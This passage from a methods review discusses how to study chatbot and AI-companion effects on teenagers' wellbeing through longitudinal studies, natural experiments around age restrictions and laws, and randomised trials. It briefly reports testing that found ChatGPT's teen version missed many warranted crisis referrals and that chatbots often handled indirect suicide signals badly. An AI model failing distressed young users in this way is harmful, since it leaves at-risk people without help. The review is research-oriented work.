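Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied that this approach hid the harm. It combined social media with television and girls with boys, and some analyses adjusted for things that social media might have changed. In 2022, Twenge and Haidt's team applied the same method to social media alone and reported median coefficients between −0.11 and −0.24 for girls.

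The critics also objected, rightly, to judging harm by the share of variation explained. In the invented table, companion use explains only about 1% of the variation in who becomes depressed. But if the gap were causal, companions would be responsible for about 25 of the 68 cases among users, which is not a trivial number. The critics' larger coefficients, however, came from questions asked at a single time, and more analyses of that kind can't show whether unhappy girls simply spend more time online.

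Researchers studying AI will have to choose which uses to examine, such as companions or homework help, and which outcomes to measure, such as loneliness or depression. They should preregister one main analysis and also publish how the result changes under other reasonable choices.

In *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (2022), Orben and colleagues used longitudinal data on 17,409 people in the UK aged 10 to 21. Their within-person model allowed the coefficients to differ by age and sex. When girls aged 11 to 13 used social media more than was usual for them, their life satisfaction tended to be lower a year later. The same was true for boys at 14 and 15, and for both sexes at 19. Lower life satisfaction also predicted more social media use a year later, at any age.

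The researchers suggested that puberty might explain the earlier windows and leaving home the later one, but they had not measured puberty directly. Testing two sexes at a dozen ages also makes a chance result more likely, though a result at three neighbouring ages for girls is harder to dismiss as chance. Pooling everyone from 10 to 18 in a chatbot study could hide an effect confined to two or three years, so the study needs enough children at each age to analyse the ages separately.

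*Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (2025), led by the paediatrician Jason Nagata, is a similar analysis of data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, which recruited 11,876 American children aged 9 and 10. The analysis covers three years, during which the children's average social media use rose from 7 to 73 minutes a day. When children used social media more than they usually did, they had more depressive symptoms than usual a year later, with coefficients of 0.07 from the second wave to the third and 0.09 from the third to the fourth. Depressive symptoms did not predict later social media use at any stage.

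This is some of the best evidence that social media harms young adolescents, because temperament and family background can't easily explain a within-person result. Sceptics can reply that the coefficients are small and that the children were going through puberty and changing schools, either of which could raise both social media use and depressive symptoms in the same year. Reverse causation also appeared in the UK cohort but not in the US one. The two studies measured different outcomes in children of different ages, so both results may be correct.

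### Studies that have followed chatbot users

The longitudinal research on chatbots is much thinner. The table gives standardised coefficients where they are available.

| Study | Participants | Waves | AI use and later outcome | Outcome and later AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 3,843 Chinese adolescents, mean age 13.2 | 2, in spring and autumn 2022 | Depression 0.018, anxiety 0.018 (neither significant) | Depression 0.104, anxiety 0.078 |
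| Hu | 1,200 Chinese college students aged 17 to 24 | 3, about 8 weeks apart | Loneliness −0.043 (not significant), then −0.166. Social anxiety 0.161, then 0.158 | Not reported in the main text |
| Zhang and colleagues | 439 US adults aged 18 to 66 | 2, about 12 months apart | Wellbeing −0.03 (not significant) | Not tested |
| Folk and Dunn | 2,149 adults in four countries, mean age 40 | 4, four months apart | More emotional isolation, no significant change in social connection | Both measures predicted more use |

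*AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) is the only one of these studies that looked at minors. It found that depressed and anxious adolescents became more dependent on AI over the following months, but that dependence on AI didn't predict later depression or anxiety. It concluded that excessive panic about AI dependence was unnecessary. Nagata and colleagues rely on this study alone when they write that existing symptoms seem to predict AI use more consistently than AI use predicts decline.

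The study can't support so strong a conclusion. The adolescents answered in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. The study also counted social robots and voice assistants such as Siri as AI. The definition that the researchers say they gave the adolescents mentions ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot released in March 2023, so it isn't clear exactly what the adolescents were asked. The study measured exposure with five questions adapted from smartphone addiction scales, on things like feeling anxious and upset when unable to use AI, which is different from measuring whether adolescents confide in a chatbot.

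Huang and colleagues had only two waves of data, so they could use only the older model. If stable temperament accounts for all the links, that model tends to produce a larger coefficient for the path that predicts the less stable measure. Dependence on a new technology may well be less stable than depression, which may explain part of the difference between 0.104 and 0.018. Still, the p-value of the null result implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.045, which makes a large average effect of this kind of dependence in 2022 unlikely.

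In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, Hu (2026) studied newer chatbots, including DeepSeek and Doubao. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second wave were less lonely eight weeks later, but the same link wasn't significant from the first wave to the second. Those who felt more supported also became more socially anxious in both intervals, and social anxiety predicted more loneliness. The link to lower loneliness appeared among students with plenty of support from family and friends (−0.287) but not among those with little (−0.023).

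If these results were causal, chatbots would mainly help students who already had people to turn to. But the random-intercept model didn't converge (the software found no stable solution), so Hu relied on the older model and acknowledges that it can't strictly separate within-person change from stable differences between students. Shyness, for example, may lead a student both to feel supported by chatbots and to find university increasingly frightening. The study also recruited whole classes without recording which students were in each class, so its p-values may be too small.

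The share of students above the usual cut-off for depression rises from 55.0% at the second wave to 72.9% at the third, but the average score barely changes, from 12.39 to 12.45. These figures can hardly both be right unless the spread of scores changed a great deal, and the reported standard deviations are almost the same. Because the main model adjusts for depression, someone should check the figures before relying on its coefficients.

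Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, for *Living with AI Companions*. How intensely people used the chatbots at the start didn't predict their wellbeing a year later, once the researchers accounted for earlier wellbeing and later use. According to the subtitle, sustained companionship "predicts lower well-being", but the significant coefficient, −0.08, links use and wellbeing at the same follow-up survey. The researchers combined it with the tendency of heavy users to remain heavy users (0.42) to get an indirect effect of −0.03.

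Someone whose marriage broke down during that year could have become unhappy first and then turned to Character.AI, and the data would look the same as if using it had made them unhappy. The model doesn't allow for this, because its equation for later use leaves out earlier wellbeing. The researchers tested whether the timing mattered by simulating people's use between the surveys, but they made the simulated values by mixing each person's first and last answers, so the test can't show whether the use or the unhappiness came first. The link shrank as they gave more weight to the first answers, as you would expect from reverse causation or from an effect that fades within months.

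The same problem affects the proposed explanation that chatbots displace human company. Heavier users spent less time with other people, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing, but the researchers asked about time with others only at follow-up. By then, more than 60% of the original 1,182 participants had dropped out.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) used four waves of data. Isolated people turned to chatbots more, and people who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more isolated. The second result appeared with a single question about emotional isolation, but chatbot use had no significant effect on social connection, which was measured with a broader scale. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that social connection is more stable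 than emotional isolation, so one would expect it to change less. That is plausible, but a single question is also a noisier measure, and Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory.

Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the surveys also asked about major events comparable to the 14-year-old's quarrel, such as break-ups and moving home. A break-up was followed by lower social connection, as expected, but not by more chatbot use. If the same is true of teenagers, such events are a less serious confounder than one might fear. Teenagers may react differently, though, and surveys four months apart could miss someone who confided in a chatbot every night for three weeks and then stopped.

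None of these studies shows how confiding in a chatbot affects 14-year-olds. Their most consistent finding is that unhappy or isolated people turn to AI. Both studies that reported on this, one of adolescents and one of adults, found it. Researchers planning a new study of teenagers should therefore expect reverse causation and measure mood often enough to detect it.

Random assignment avoids this problem. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (−0.10), and the difference remained two weeks after they had gone back to using AI (−0.16). They also spent more time with other people. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, so the result is weak evidence about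 AI companions, and the study covered only four weeks.

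## Using product changes and new laws as natural experiments

When a company takes a chatbot away from every user under 18 on the same day, teenagers lose it regardless of their mood, and researchers can compare them with similar people who kept it. Such a change can affect millions of teenagers for years, whereas the ChatGPT trial described above lasted four weeks.

### Difference-in-differences

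Suppose a company removes a feature for users under 18, and over the next three months their distress falls by 0.08 SD. Something else, such as the end of exams, may have helped. The researchers therefore look at 18- and 19-year-old users, who kept the feature, and find that their distress fell by 0.02 SD. They subtract one change from the other:

(−0.08) − (−0.02) = −0.06 SD

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It compares only the changes in each group, so it doesn't matter if the younger users were unhappier to begin with. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the removal, an assumption called parallel trends. If the younger users would have improved by 0.05 SD anyway, because only they had exams, the true effect is −0.03 SD.

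Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the removal, but they can check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier waves and in the same months of the previous year. Comparing the same months matters because many American 17-year-olds spend the autumn applying to colleges, while many 18-year-olds have just started at one. Researchers should also keep everyone in the group they belonged to on the day of the removal, even those who turn 18 a month later.

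The best-known study of this kind is about Facebook, which opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then spread to other American colleges in stages. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with the change at colleges still waiting. They could do this only because a national health survey had been collecting data from students since before Facebook existed. They found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. The result applies to college students and an early version of Facebook, so it can't be used to predict how chatbots affect 14-year-olds.

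### Age cut-offs

A permanent age limit allows another comparison, known as regression discontinuity. People aged 17 years and 11 months differ little from people aged 18 years and one month, except that only the older group can use the unrestricted product. If distress jumps at the 18th birthday instead of changing gradually with age, the product may be the reason.

Age limits leak. Suppose 30% of those just under 18 have the unrestricted version, because they gave a false age, and 90% of those just over 18 have it. The chance of having it rises by 60 percentage points at 18. If distress jumps by 0.03 SD, the estimated effect of the unrestricted version is

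0.03 / 0.60 = 0.05 SD

Researchers divide the jump at 18 by 0.60 because only 60 in every 100 people changed version at that age, and those 60 must have produced the whole jump. The estimate applies only to people who changed version at 18, so it doesn't measure how the unrestricted version affects teenagers who lied about their age to get it.

The calculation also assumes that nothing else affecting distress changes at 18, which is unlikely. Other apps lift their restrictions then, British and Australian teenagers can buy alcohol, and many young patients move to adult mental health services. Leaving school is less of a problem, because classmates leave on the same date whatever their birthdays. Researchers can estimate the jump in distress at 18 among people who don't use chatbots and subtract it. They can also exclude answers from the weeks around the birthday, because the birthday itself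 may cheer people up. But a harm that takes a year to develop won't appear as a jump, since someone aged 18 years and one month has had the unrestricted version for only a month.

Natural experiments work best where a company checks users' identities. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), a comparison of six romantic AI platforms, found that the Chinese platforms used real-name verification. On one of them, Maoxiang, verified minors stay in a restricted mode until they turn 18. The English-language platforms had only minimal safeguards, which relied on users' declarations.

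### Character.AI in November 2025

Character.AI is an app where people talk to characters that other users created. On 29 October 2025, facing lawsuits and pressure from regulators, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). The ban took full effect on 25 November.

SiliconANGLE (2025) estimated that it would affect about 10% of the app's 20 million users. A year later, US state attorneys general counted 2.1 million minors' accounts among more than 21 million American accounts, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). Even if each of the minors' accounts belonged to a different teenager, only about one in ten of the roughly 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17 had one, so an ordinary cohort would include few teenagers with accounts.

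The obvious comparison group is Character.AI users aged 18 and 19. The baseline has to date from before the announcement, because the company began restricting minors' access before 25 November. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that the company first limited minors to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks. A questionnaire from mid-November would have reached teenagers who were already losing access.

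The timing of later waves also matters. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), users of companion apps described age restrictions as taking away something that helped them cope, and asked for time to adjust. Distress might therefore rise for a few weeks and then fall, so a study that stopped at Christmas could reach the opposite conclusion from one that continued until June. The effect of losing a companion also may not be the reverse of the effect of starting to use one, since a girl may be miserable without her chatbot even if it never made her happier.

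No published study appears to have measured the moods of the app's under-18 users before the announcement. The surveys by Zhang and colleagues covered only adults. Old chats could show how much someone used the app, but they may soon be unavailable. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and has since found a buyer for the platform. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) reminded users that they could export their data. Under-18 accounts and their data will not pass to the buyer, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), which does not say what will happen to them. A court hearing on the sale is due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around 31 December. Families who might later share old chats with researchers would be wise to export them before then, if they still can.

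### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. The company estimates users' ages instead of verifying them, and automatically gives the teen version to anyone it identifies as a minor, according to ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026). The launch affected far more young people than Character.AI's ban. Forty percent of 9-to-17-year-olds said they had used ChatGPT in a survey cited in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*.

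ChatGPT for Teens was a smaller change than its name suggests, because it is a collection of settings and safeguards within ChatGPT. OpenAI had already introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in January 2026 it announced that it would automatically give minors an under-18 experience. Many teenagers therefore moved from one restricted version to another.

The Youth AI Safety Institute called the launch a natural experiment and tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after it. Some protections still worked, such as the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others got worse. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers considered warranted. A researcher who assumed the new version was safer in every way could therefore misinterpret a change in teenagers' mood.

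ChatGPT users aged 18 and 19 could again serve as the comparison group, but the launch coincided with the start of the American school year, which affects 16-year-olds and new college students differently. Researchers could check for this using Australia, where the school year starts around the end of January. SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026) reports that Australia was the last market to get the teen version, on 8 September. For three weeks, Australian teenagers could serve as a comparison for teenagers elsewhere, which is long enough to detect an effect on homework or sleep but probably not on friendships.

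RAND's surveys of 12-to-21-year-olds, described in the first section, predate the launch and cover both sides of the age limit. Repeating them could reveal a large shift in how many minors turn to chatbots when distressed, but with about 1,000 participants, they are much too small to detect a change of 0.06 SD in mood.

### Laws on AI companions

California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to SmarterArticles, it requires companion chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, to have a protocol for suicidal users, and to detect minors and filter what they see. Researchers could compare Californian teenagers with those in states without such a law.

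Comparing teenagers in California and Nevada works only if companies treat the two groups differently. A company may find it simpler to change its product everywhere, and the comparison would then show no effect even if the law had helped teenagers across the country. Researchers could check whether the chatbots differ by sending the scripted messages recommended earlier from accounts in both states.

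The federal Youth Risk Behavior Survey has long measured sadness and suicidal thoughts among high school students, so researchers have some data from before the law, but they have no record of which students used companions. In RAND's survey, about a fifth of young people sought advice from chatbots when distressed. If the law lowered distress by 0.06 SD in that fifth and had no effect on the rest, the average would fall by only about 0.01 SD.

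More laws may follow. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026. If several pass and take effect on different dates, researchers could repeat the Facebook design with states in place of colleges. They should compare each state only with states that don't yet have a law. Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that the standard calculation also uses places that changed earlier as comparisons, which distorts the result if effects build up over time. Legislators may also act after an unusually bad year, when distress would have fallen even without the law.

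A national ban would leave researchers without an unaffected state to use as a comparison. The GUARD Act, which would bar AI companions for under-18s throughout the US, passed the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 and was awaiting a full Senate vote in October. If it becomes law, researchers will have to use 18- and 19-year-olds or teenagers in other countries as comparison groups.

### False ages and age prediction

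The 14-year-old from the first section may have told ChatGPT that she is 19. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that test accounts it had registered as adults never switched to the teen version, even after the testers told the chatbot they were 13. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes Character.AI's age limits as weakly enforced and easy to get around with a false age. The day after Character.AI announced the ban, Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about the company's planned age checks.

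Suppose a company tries to remove a feature for users under 18 but misjudges some users' ages, so it removes the feature from only 70% of under-18s and also from 10% of users aged 18 and 19. The share who lost the feature then differs by only 60 percentage points between the two groups, and a true effect of −0.06 SD appears as −0.036 SD. Researchers can correct this by dividing the observed effect by 0.60, as they would at an age cut-off. If the company doesn't share its records, they can estimate the 0.60 by asking participants to open the app and report which version they have.

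Researchers should group participants by their real age, which a parent or school can confirm, and not by the age on the account. OpenAI predicts age partly from when people use ChatGPT and what they discuss, so a 16-year-old who writes about her parents' divorce at two in the morning might pass for an adult and keep the feature. Teenagers who kept the feature might therefore have been unhappier from the start than those who lost it, which would bias a comparison between the two groups.

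### Other apps and simultaneous changes

Teenagers who lose access to a chatbot or one of its features can switch to another chatbot. If half of them find the same feature elsewhere, a study of the change will underestimate the feature's effect on the people who use it. That smaller estimate may still be useful to a minister considering a ban, because teenagers would switch apps after a ban too. But parents want to know how a chatbot affects their child. To estimate that, researchers need to record every chatbot each teenager uses, including those the change or law didn't affect.

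Other changes may hit the same age group at the same time. In summer 2026, Meta agreed to change its social media platforms and strengthen safeguards under an $18 billion settlement, according to Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids*. If those changes reach under-18s in the months after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, a simple difference-in-differences will credit ChatGPT with the effects of both. Teenagers who don't use ChatGPT can help separate them, as in this invented example:

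| Change in distress (SD) | Under 18 | 18 and 19 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users | −0.08 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Non-users | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

Distress among younger non-users of ChatGPT fell by 0.02 SD relative to older non-users, so something other than ChatGPT caused that difference. Subtracting it from the estimate for users leaves an effect of −0.04 SD for the teen version. This correction assumes that Meta's changes would affect ChatGPT users and non-users equally, which is doubtful if heavy users of one app are also heavy users of the other.

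When two changes happen close together, different age cutoffs can help researchers separate their effects. Australia's social media age limit took effect on 10 December 2025, 15 days after Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists the ban as applying to Australian users. Under-16s were subject to both changes. Australians aged 16 and 17 lost open-ended chat on Character.AI but could keep their social media accounts, so they are the group to compare with 18- and 19-year-olds when studying the effect of the chat ban alone.

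### Why the cohort has to come first

Character.AI gave 27 days' notice of its ban, and OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens the same day it announced it. SmarterArticles estimates that ethics review would take about two months for a newly funded team studying teenagers. A team that starts planning when it hears the news will therefore be too late to collect baseline data.

Asking people afterward how they felt before a change is a poor substitute for surveying them beforehand. A girl who is unhappy in January may remember her old chatbot as a comfort or blame it for her unhappiness, and she can't reliably reconstruct her depression score from October. Researchers also need several waves from before the change to check for parallel trends. Following the same people gives more precise estimates, too. If distress scores correlate 0.6 from one wave to the next, a difference-in-differences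 analysis needs 60% fewer people per wave than it would with a new sample each time.

Existing cohorts may fill some of the gaps. Members of the ABCD study, described in the previous section, were about 16 to 20 when Character.AI imposed its ban. If one in ten of those still under 18 used the app, however, that amounts to a few hundred people at most, too few to detect an effect of 0.06 SD. (Australia is also following a cohort to evaluate its social media age limit, which the section on recruitment discusses.)

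Old posts on public forums are another possible baseline. *What Parents Can See* (2026) searched a large archive of Reddit posts for mentions of AI companions, including 1.1 million usable posts from r/teenagers. Because posts are dated, researchers could compare what the same people wrote before and after a ban. But researchers would know little about most of these people beyond what they chose to post, and many teenagers never post.

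### What Reddit posts show about companion users

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used Reddit posts to study people who started using the companion app Replika. They found 3,451 people who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep", and treated each person's first post in a Replika forum as the start of use. They collected all of that person's Reddit posts from the year before and the year after. The comparison groups were people who posted in forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted in forums about voice assistants, and people who posted about neither. Matching the groups on earlier posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress left 1,984 Replika users for the difference-in-differences analysis.

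Software classified the posts. The share with signs of loneliness rose 0.44 percentage points more among Replika users than among matched people who didn't post about AI. The difference was 0.61 points for suicidal thoughts and 1.67 for depression. All three shares also rose relative to the other two groups. Replika users wrote more about other people too, which Yuan and colleagues count as a benefit.

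This study is called quasi-experimental because it imitates an experiment without random assignment. But people chose when to start, so it lacks the main strength of a natural experiment. Difference-in-differences controls for stable traits such as a gloomy temperament, but not for whatever led someone to start using Replika that week. One of the 18 adults interviewed for the study had lost his girlfriend and chose a chatbot character that resembled her. A bereavement like his would make someone lonelier after the start date with or without a chatbot.

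Another problem is that the start date is the date of someone's first post in a Replika forum, so all their posts in those forums fall in the second year. Yuan and colleagues don't mention removing these posts. Someone who writes "I talk to my Replika because I'm lonely" may therefore count as lonelier than before, even if they felt just as lonely a year earlier and had no reason to mention it.

Some people may also have joined the forums because they were upset with Replika. The study looked for users in posts from January 2023 onward, and in February the company abruptly removed the app's erotic roleplay, which distressed many users. Part of the apparent effect of starting to use a companion may therefore come from losing one. The removal would make a better natural experiment, because the company imposed it on users regardless of their mood. Researchers would still learn little about minors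 from it, since Reddit users are pseudonymous and the study didn't establish their ages.

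## Trials that can fairly be run with minors

Researchers decide what to change in a randomised trial, whereas a company or legislature decides in a natural experiment. Chance determines only which children in the trial get the change, so the researchers share responsibility for its effects on those children. Some of the most informative trials would therefore be wrong to run.

### Equipoise

Researchers may randomly assign participants to two conditions only if experts are uncertain which is better for them. Ethicists call this uncertainty equipoise. Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that it has to exist among experts as a group, and that an individual researcher may have a hunch. A psychologist who suspects that chatbots harm sleep can still run a trial of a night-time limit on chatbot use, as long as well-informed colleagues disagree about which condition is better.

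Giving an AI companion to half of a group of 400 lonely 13-year-olds who have never used one would be the most direct test of whether companions make lonely children lonelier, but it would be hard to justify. Even if the disagreement among the longitudinal studies described earlier about the average effect supports a claim of equipoise, a companion could still harm individual children. In the simulations by Mock and colleagues, chatbots often responded badly to indirect signs of suicide risk. If a child becomes attached to the companion, the researchers can't undo that when the trial ends. The team could instead offer these children a counsellor or a lunchtime club, so it would need grounds for thinking a companion app at least as good.

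Similarly, according to the UK government's feasibility study, giving young children phones to see what happens might well fail ethical review.

A time limit for children who already use a chatbot is easier to defend, because the trial doesn't introduce them to anything. It still carries a risk. Most young people in RAND's survey who sought emotional advice from chatbots had told nobody, so a limit could cut a girl off from the only place where she talks about her problems. (The law sorts such risks into categories, which the section on parental permission explains.)

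| Assigned by chance | To whom | Is there equipoise? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI companion | Lonely children who have none | No, for the reasons above |
| A daily limit or night-time cut-off | Children who already use a chatbot | Yes. Sleep may improve, but some children may lose support. |
| A safer setting | Children who already use a chatbot | Only if its benefit is in doubt. Nobody should switch off crisis referrals to create a comparison group. |
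| An AI literacy course | Classes or schools where pupils already use AI | Yes. Pupils may become more careful, or more confident and heavier users. |
| One of two tutoring designs | Pupils who already use AI for schoolwork | Yes, until one proves to teach worse |

Many widely used measures could fairly be tested in trials with minors. *Smartphone and Social Media Interventions* (Yap, Fokas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 70 ways of helping young people control their phone and social media use. It classed 18 as widely adopted but unevaluated, including platforms' own time limits and school courses on digital citizenship. Millions of children already get these without anyone knowing whether they work, so it is hard to object to a trial that gives them to a random half of a few thousand volunteers.

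There is also a precedent for randomising settings. *Testing user controls with children* (2025) reports an online trial of a social media sign-up page, run by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, and the Behavioural Insights Team. The trial randomised how the page framed the choice of what content children wanted to see.

### Encouragement and delayed starts

Researchers often can't make a family follow an assignment, and with minors they may not want to. In an encouragement design, researchers randomize only who gets encouragement or help, and families then choose what to do. When OpenAI's parental controls launched in 2025, they let parents turn off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. A team could, for example, call a random half of 1,000 families and talk the parents through turning it off.

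Suppose 50% of the families who got the call turn memory off, compared with 10% of the others, and loneliness ends up 0.04 SD lower in the group that got the call. As with the leaky age limits in the previous section, researchers divide by the difference in uptake:

−0.04 / (0.50 − 0.10) = −0.10 SD

This is the effect on children whose parents turned memory off because of the call, assuming the call affected them in no other way. That assumption is doubtful if the call also got parents talking to their children about chatbots, so the other families should get a call of the same length about chatbots that doesn't mention the memory setting. With a 40-point difference in uptake, a trial of this kind also needs about six times as many families as one in which everybody follows the assignment (1 / 0.40² = 6.25).

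In a delayed-start design, every school gets the intervention, but at a randomly assigned time. Half of the schools might teach an AI literacy course this January and the other half next January. Head teachers find this easier to accept than being left out, and an AI model update in June affects both groups equally. But the comparison ends when the second group starts, so a trial with a one-year delay can't measure the effect after three years. Schools that are waiting may also start teaching the subject themselves.

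### Randomising whole schools

If half of a class takes an AI literacy course, the other half will hear about it from their classmates. Researchers can avoid this by assigning whole schools to take the course or not, so that friends mostly end up in the same group.

The disadvantage is that pupils at the same school resemble each other. They share teachers and a neighbourhood, so 100 pupils from one school provide less information than 100 pupils from 100 schools. Statisticians measure the resemblance with the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in scores that lies between schools. Take 30 schools of 100 pupils and a correlation of 0.02. The number of pupils has to be divided by the "design effect":

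1 + (100 − 1) × 0.02 = 2.98

3,000 / 2.98 ≈ 1,007

The 3,000 pupils carry as much information as about 1,007 independent ones. If half of the schools get the course, the smallest difference that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is

2.8 × √(4 / 1,007) ≈ 0.18 SD

The square root is the standard error of the difference between two groups of equal size, measured in standard deviations. The 2.8 is 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance.

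| Design | Pupils | Equivalent independent pupils | Detectable difference (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 schools of 100 | 3,000 | 1,007 | 0.18 |
| 30 schools of 200 | 6,000 | 1,205 | 0.16 |
| 60 schools of 50 | 3,000 | 1,515 | 0.14 |
| Pupils assigned individually | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.10 |

Adding schools improves a trial's ability to detect small effects much more than adding pupils within each school. This ability also depends on the outcome, because test scores differ between schools far more than mood does. If the correlation between pupils in the same school is 0.2, which is common for test scores in American schools, a trial with the original 3,000 pupils could detect only differences of at least 0.47 SD, unless the researchers adjusted for earlier results.

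A more serious problem for chatbot studies is that most pupils may not have the behaviour a course is meant to change. If a course on confiding in chatbots helps only the one pupil in five who confides in them, it would have to improve those pupils' mood by nearly 0.9 SD to raise the school average by 0.18 SD. Researchers should identify these pupils before assigning schools to groups and make the main comparison among them. With 20 such pupils per school, the trial could detect an effect of 0.27 SD on their mood.

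In a trial that limits the use of companion chatbots, assigning teenagers individually is probably better than assigning them in groups, since teenagers can give up a chatbot on their own without being cut off from their friends.

### The British pilots and the Bradford trial

The closest precedents concern social media. The UK government's *Children and parents to pilot social media bans, time limits and curfews* announced pilots in 300 homes to assess the impact on sleep, family life and schoolwork. The research company Savanta interviewed 309 households with a child aged 13 to 17, ran the restrictions from 2 to 31 May 2026, and interviewed 307 of them again in June. The restrictions covered six platforms, including Snapchat, TikTok and Instagram, but not WhatsApp or YouTube. The table uses figures from Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026).

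| Group | Households | Kept to it fully | Mostly | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes a day per app | 76 | 32 | 28 | 15 |
| No social media from 9pm to 7am | 81 | 53 | 23 | 5 |
| Apps removed | 74 | 51 | 19 | 3 |
| No change | 78 | n/a | n/a | n/a |

Participants often reported better sleep and concentration, and some felt cut off from their friends. But families went into the group they felt most comfortable with, so the pilots were not a randomised trial. Some households also switched restrictions after allocation. The curfew appeared to be the easiest restriction to enforce, but many families in that group already took phones away at bedtime. On 15 June, while interviews were still going on, the Prime Minister announced a social media ban. Savanta states that the study was not designed to establish causal effects.

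Random allocation would have made the groups comparable, though some families might have refused to take part if they could be assigned to remove the apps. Even then, a trial with two groups of about 77 could have reliably detected only differences of about 0.45 SD or larger. Pilots of this size are more useful for finding practical problems, such as teenagers switching to an old phone.

The Bradford trial is much stronger. The University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study* calls it the first major trial of reducing adolescents' social media use. Amy Orben leads it with Dan Lewer of Born in Bradford, a long-running health research programme. According to the trial registry entry, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), the team aims to recruit 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 from 10 to 12 schools between September 2026 and March 2027.

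The team randomly assigns 30 to 36 whole year groups to one of two conditions, and every school has at least one year group in each. In one condition, a phone app limits social media to an hour a day in total and blocks it from 9pm to 7am. In the other, pupils install the same app, but it only records their use. The main outcome is anxiety after six weeks, and the team will also measure depression and wellbeing.

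Assigning year groups triples the number of units without recruiting more schools, and comparing year groups within a school removes the differences between schools. If pupils in a year group resemble each other as much as in the earlier example, the trial could detect an effect of about 0.16 SD. The drawback is some leakage between siblings and between friends in different years. Pupils will also know which condition they are in. According to the UK government's study, there is no placebo for giving up social media, and people may feel better simply because they believe they are doing something healthy.

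A chatbot trial could copy most of this design, including giving both groups the app. It should add chatbots to the list of recorded apps, because a boy who loses access to TikTok at 9 p.m. may spend the rest of the evening with an AI companion. It should also follow participants for longer. The Bradford pupils answer their last planned questionnaire at six weeks, although the team will interview about 30 of them, some after six months. Yap and colleagues found that follow-up beyond six months is rare in this field and that effects often fade. A year-long restriction may be unrealistic, but researchers can keep measuring both groups for a year after a six-week restriction and still compare randomly assigned groups.

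### Trials of AI tutoring

Schools have already run randomised trials of AI. In 2023, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran four 90-minute maths sessions with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school, and published the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). They randomly assigned each class to practise with its usual materials, a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, or a tutoring version that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used the usual materials, while those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as that group.

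Before the trial, it was reasonable to expect both chatbots to help. A researcher who now wanted to give pupils a plain chatbot for maths practice would have to explain why the harm wouldn't recur, perhaps because newer models teach better. Comparing two tutoring versions would be easier to justify. The pupils who did worse didn't think they had learned less, so a study that relied on their opinions would have missed the harm.

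Researchers can also assign the AI to adults who work with children. In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), Rose Wang and colleagues randomly gave some of 900 tutors an AI assistant that suggested what to say next. The tutors taught 1,800 American schoolchildren, who never talked to the AI. Children whose tutors had the assistant were four percentage points more likely to master a topic.

Neither trial shows what AI tutoring does to friendships or mood, or to learning over several years. But both trials assigned pupils at random, so later school records could reveal longer-term effects on learning if the schools and families agreed to share them.

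### What adult trials leave open

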